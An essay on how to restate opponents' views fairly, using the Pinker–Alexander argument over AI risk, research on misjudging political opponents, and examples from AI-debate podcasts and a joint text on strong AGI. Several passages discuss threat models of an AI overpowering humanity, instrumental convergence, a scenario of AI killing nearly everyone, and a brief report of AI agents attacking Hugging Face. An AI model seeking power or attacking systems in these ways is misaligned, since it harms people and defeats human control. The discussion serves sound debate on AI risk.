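If half of a project's time is spent waiting, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes it only about twice as fast. If a tenth is spent waiting, the AI finishes about ten times as fast. A better scientist may also need fewer experiments, and breaking into a computer involves hardly any waiting. So it matters how much of what an AI would have to do to overpower people must wait for the physical world. This is a steelman of Pinker's argument, though. He wrote about limits to knowledge, not delays, and might not want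 his argument changed this way.

His claim that an intelligent system is good at some problems and not others also survives. Alexander replies that abilities tend to go together. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also mentions a 2017 parody arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because "large" can mean tall, wide or heavy, yet a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person. These are good replies to anyone who thinks that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but they do not show that an AI will soon be better at everything. An AI would only have to be better at the things that keeping control depends on, and the two men could usefully discuss what those are.

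The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker also says the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, rests on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. His opponents would reject this account of their argument too. In a LessWrong discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, readers complained that his earlier phrase about an "alpha-male lust for domination" ignores instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would seek resources to achieve almost any goal. Singal correctly explains that the imagined AI has nothing against the people it uses as material. One can still doubt whether real systems will pursue one goal so single-mindedly. Singal thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so on a much smaller scale.

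One of Pinker's objections, quoted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), is that his opponents start from a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. This is the sceptics' argument that extinction looks conjunctive, meaning that it seems to require several things all to be true. The objection does not depend on omniscience or dominance, so a better definition of superintelligence does not weaken it.

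Pinker (2026) makes a simpler mistake in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his second reply to Alexander. He quotes the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. He then writes that Alexander has given no dates for extinction, but that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the authors' most likely year. The authors meant the most likely year for someone to build AGI. A reader could easily think they expected everyone to die in 2027, which the passage he quotes contradicts. He is more careful with Alexander's probability of extinction, which he gives as between one in five and one in three, linking to a post for each figure.

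### Alexander's account of Pinker

Alexander makes a similar mistake. He writes that at each new GPT model, Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. Part of his evidence is Pinker's 2023 remark, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but a person can doubt exponential improvement and still expect steady improvement. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a milder account of the emails that he, Alexander, Pinker and others exchanged in 2022. Aaronson says that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

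Pinker might accept something like this: "AI systems will keep improving at particular tasks, and language models have become much more capable than I expected. But each is a mechanism with its own strengths and gaps, and being clever does not make it want power. The dangers to take seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. Careful engineering, independent oversight and human control will do more to address them than stories of doom." The concession about language models and the list of dangers come from IT之家's summary of his letter. Pinker himself stresses mechanisms, and the blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) traces this emphasis to his research on how the mind computes regular and irregular verbs.

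Alexander's complaint about Pinker's record mostly still holds under this restatement, because Pinker has conceded that he underestimated language models. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that bigger models would keep failing at problems like adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 did this easily. Alexander's argument that the next models will probably be better also holds, but Pinker's view, as restated, already includes this. They still disagree about how far the improvement will go. Alexander writes that nobody has a compelling reason to place the limit at any particular point. This counts against anyone who is sure AI will stop short of human level, but it gives little support to the claim that the limit is far above that level.

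The personal quarrel also contains a misreading. Alexander had accused Pinker of using his time "to say, or to boost other people saying" insulting things about people who fear AI, such as that they are paranoid. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names. But Alexander had written "us" and had included insults that Pinker only passed on, so Pinker could sincerely deny insulting Alexander and still leave most of the accusation unanswered. They also misunderstood each other about the debate. Pinker refused it because he thought it was a bad way to find the truth. Alexander agreed, but said he had wanted it so that he could confront Pinker with his own words.

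Pinker did follow one of Dennett's rules when he told Alexander that they agree on almost everything. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in Rand's voice, gives a more useful list of their points of agreement. It says both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. If both would accept that summary, they are closer on policy than their two months of argument suggested.

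Part of the difficulty is deciding whose view to restate. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that although critics say their work will destroy the world, the AI safety community has "no standard argument to respond to". Pinker has had the same trouble for years. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replied to him that a careful case for AI safety already existed, which accepted AI's benefits and put the risk fairly low. The term "doomer scenarios" covers that case, Yudkowsky's webcam example and Alexander's one-in-five estimate, and no single paraphrase could satisfy all their proponents. A writer who restates one named person's view can at least ask that person whether the restatement is accurate.

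### What experiments have found

Americans misjudge their political opponents. In a 2019 survey by the research group More in Common, Democrats and Republicans each thought that about 55 per cent of the other side held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30 per cent. Moore-Berg and colleagues found in 2020 that each party thought the other disliked and dehumanised it about twice as much as it did. In a 2012 study, Graham, Nosek and Haidt had more than 2,000 people fill in a questionnaire about morality, either as themselves or as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants exaggerated how far apart the two sides were, and liberals were the least accurate, which is some evidence against Krugman's claim.

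People do better when they have to give their opponents' reasons. Brand, Brady and Stafford ran a version of the ideological Turing test with 1,200 people in Britain, 200 on each side of three divisive topics, including Brexit. Participants wrote reasons for and against their own position, and people on the other side rated them. A reason passed if opponents agreed with it at least as much as with reasons their own side had written. The researchers found high mutual understanding on all three topics. Participants who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. This is a correlation, and fair-minded people may just be better at the task.

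The British result is compatible with the American ones. A person can know the standard arguments for leaving the European Union and still badly misjudge how many Leavers are fanatics. Giving one short reason is also easier than answering Caplan's questions convincingly for an hour.

Correcting people's beliefs about the other side can improve the tone of a debate. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments on about 32,000 Americans and found that 23 reduced dislike of the other party. Correcting false beliefs about opponents' views was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. But in these treatments the researchers gave participants the correct information, whereas people who restate a view have to work out for themselves what it is.

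Bruneau and Saxe (2012) came closer to the restatement test. They paired white Americans with Mexican immigrants in Arizona, and Israelis with Palestinians. One person described the difficulties their group faced, and the other summarised the description in their own words. White Americans and Israelis, the more powerful groups, thought better of the other group after summarising. Mexican immigrants and Palestinians benefited more from speaking and being heard. The researchers measured warmth towards the other group, not accuracy or agreement.

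Taking an opponent's perspective can make agreement less likely. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) had people write arguments for a position they opposed. Those who first imagined the point of view of someone who held that position became less open to changing their minds. Their arguments appealed to the other person's values and did not persuade the writers themselves. Restating an opposing view well may therefore not convert the person who restates it.

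Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired more than 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 suggested other wordings for one person's messages before they were sent, such as a restatement of the partner's point or a more polite version. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opponents' right to their views, but opinions on guns did not shift systematically. The suggestions improved tone and made people feel better understood. It is doubtful that they improved actual understanding, because senders could accept GPT-3's paraphrase without having to write one themselves.

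Tessler and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, tested whether an AI system could help people find common ground. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted statements meant to express what the group had in common. Members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it. The full study had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference, and judged them clearer and less biased. Group members' own views also moved closer together. The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison slightly favours the AI. The study also did not test whether members could explain one another's reasons afterwards, and people can endorse a shared statement without being able to do that.

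There is much less evidence for double crux, and most of it is reports from people who have used it. On AI risk, the best evidence is still the adversarial collaboration, where good summaries of the other side's case did not lead to agreement.

### Uses in the AI debate

Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, tried out the ideological Turing test before debating Robin Hanson in July 2024. Shapira put the chance of doom at 50 per cent and Hanson put it below 1 per cent, so Shapira recorded an episode in which he argued Hanson's side as strongly as he could. He had plenty of Hanson's arguments to draw on. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson argues that companies will build early AIs to fit into human jobs, so the AIs will share many human habits, and that law and competition, rather than goodwill, keep the peace among people. The episode was good preparation but not a full test, because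 no panel of Hanson's supporters had to tell Shapira from one of their own.

In 2023 Shapira gave Hanson a passing grade for his summary of the doomers' view, but complained that most of the essay around it was about something else and barely touched the main crux, whether software could improve itself extremely fast. Hanson could describe his opponents' argument accurately and still spend most of his effort on a different one, which is why Dennett's rules require the restatement before the criticism.

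In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira tried again with Steven Balik, a short seller who accuses Yudkowsky of "calling for bombing". One segment is titled "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", though that was the verdict of Shapira's own show. In the next segment, the two men find common ground. Even if the restatement was perfect, it did little to soften Balik's tone. In the opening clip, Shapira reminds him that they spent the whole discussion agreeing that Yudkowsky was not really calling for bombing. Balik replies that if Yudkowsky is going to mention airstrikes, he will go on calling him an "esoterrorist".

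People who disagree can also check for misreading by writing a joint text. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both appeared in April 2025, and many readers treated them as opposites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. That November, they and several "AI 2027" authors published a list of their agreements in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds what they call "strong AGI", and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own AI research. They left open whether strong AGI is close.

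Signing a joint text is a stricter check than accepting a restatement, because both sides endorse the same words and neither can blame the other's paraphrase. The *Asterisk* list also shifted the dispute from "Is AI a normal technology?", which sounds like a clash of world views, to "How soon will someone build strong AGI?", which is a forecast. People who sign a joint text can still disagree without noticing, since two people may sign a sentence about "the near future" with different decades in mind. Applying Chalmers's banned-word test to each sentence before signing would catch some of these differences.

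### Objections

Restating a view takes time. *Quillette*, which published both of Pinker's replies, lists the first as an eight-minute read and the second as 52 minutes, and the argument was still going after two months. Nobody can do this for every post about AI, but a single question can reveal many misreadings. Singal criticises a newspaper column by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who argued that AI leaders' apocalyptic tone reflects Rationalist culture, not secret evidence. Newport contrasted them with calmer observers, including the Chinese government. Singal calls this "the claim that we should defer to the judgment of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. On Singal's own account of the column, Newport seems to have offered China as evidence that informed people can stay calm, which is a much weaker claim. One email to Newport would have settled what he meant. Restating a view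 is most worth the time where a misreading would do damage, as in a law, a lawsuit or an essay that thousands of people will read.

A careful restatement can also make a dishonest speaker look respectable. Someone who invents a scandal about an AI researcher gains when a person readers trust sets it out clearly and fairly. Such a speaker can also exploit the test by rejecting every restatement, so that critics never earn the right to reply. Someone using a motte-and-bailey has an obvious reason to do this. After two or three attempts, the critic can fairly ask the speaker to write the claim down, then criticise exactly what was written. Rogers's test requires only accuracy, so the critic can show that a smear is a smear by restating it accurately, and need not do so in public or add compliments.

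The last objection is that understanding a view does not make it true. A sceptic could pass an ideological Turing test for astrology and still be right to think it is nonsense. Nor does passing make someone a reliable judge of the view, since a person can state its arguments fluently without knowing whether their premises are true. An accurate restatement can also widen a disagreement. A listener might agree with Hubinger when she thinks he means that chatbots might do some serious damage, then decide he is wrong when she learns that he meant the death of everyone within ten years.
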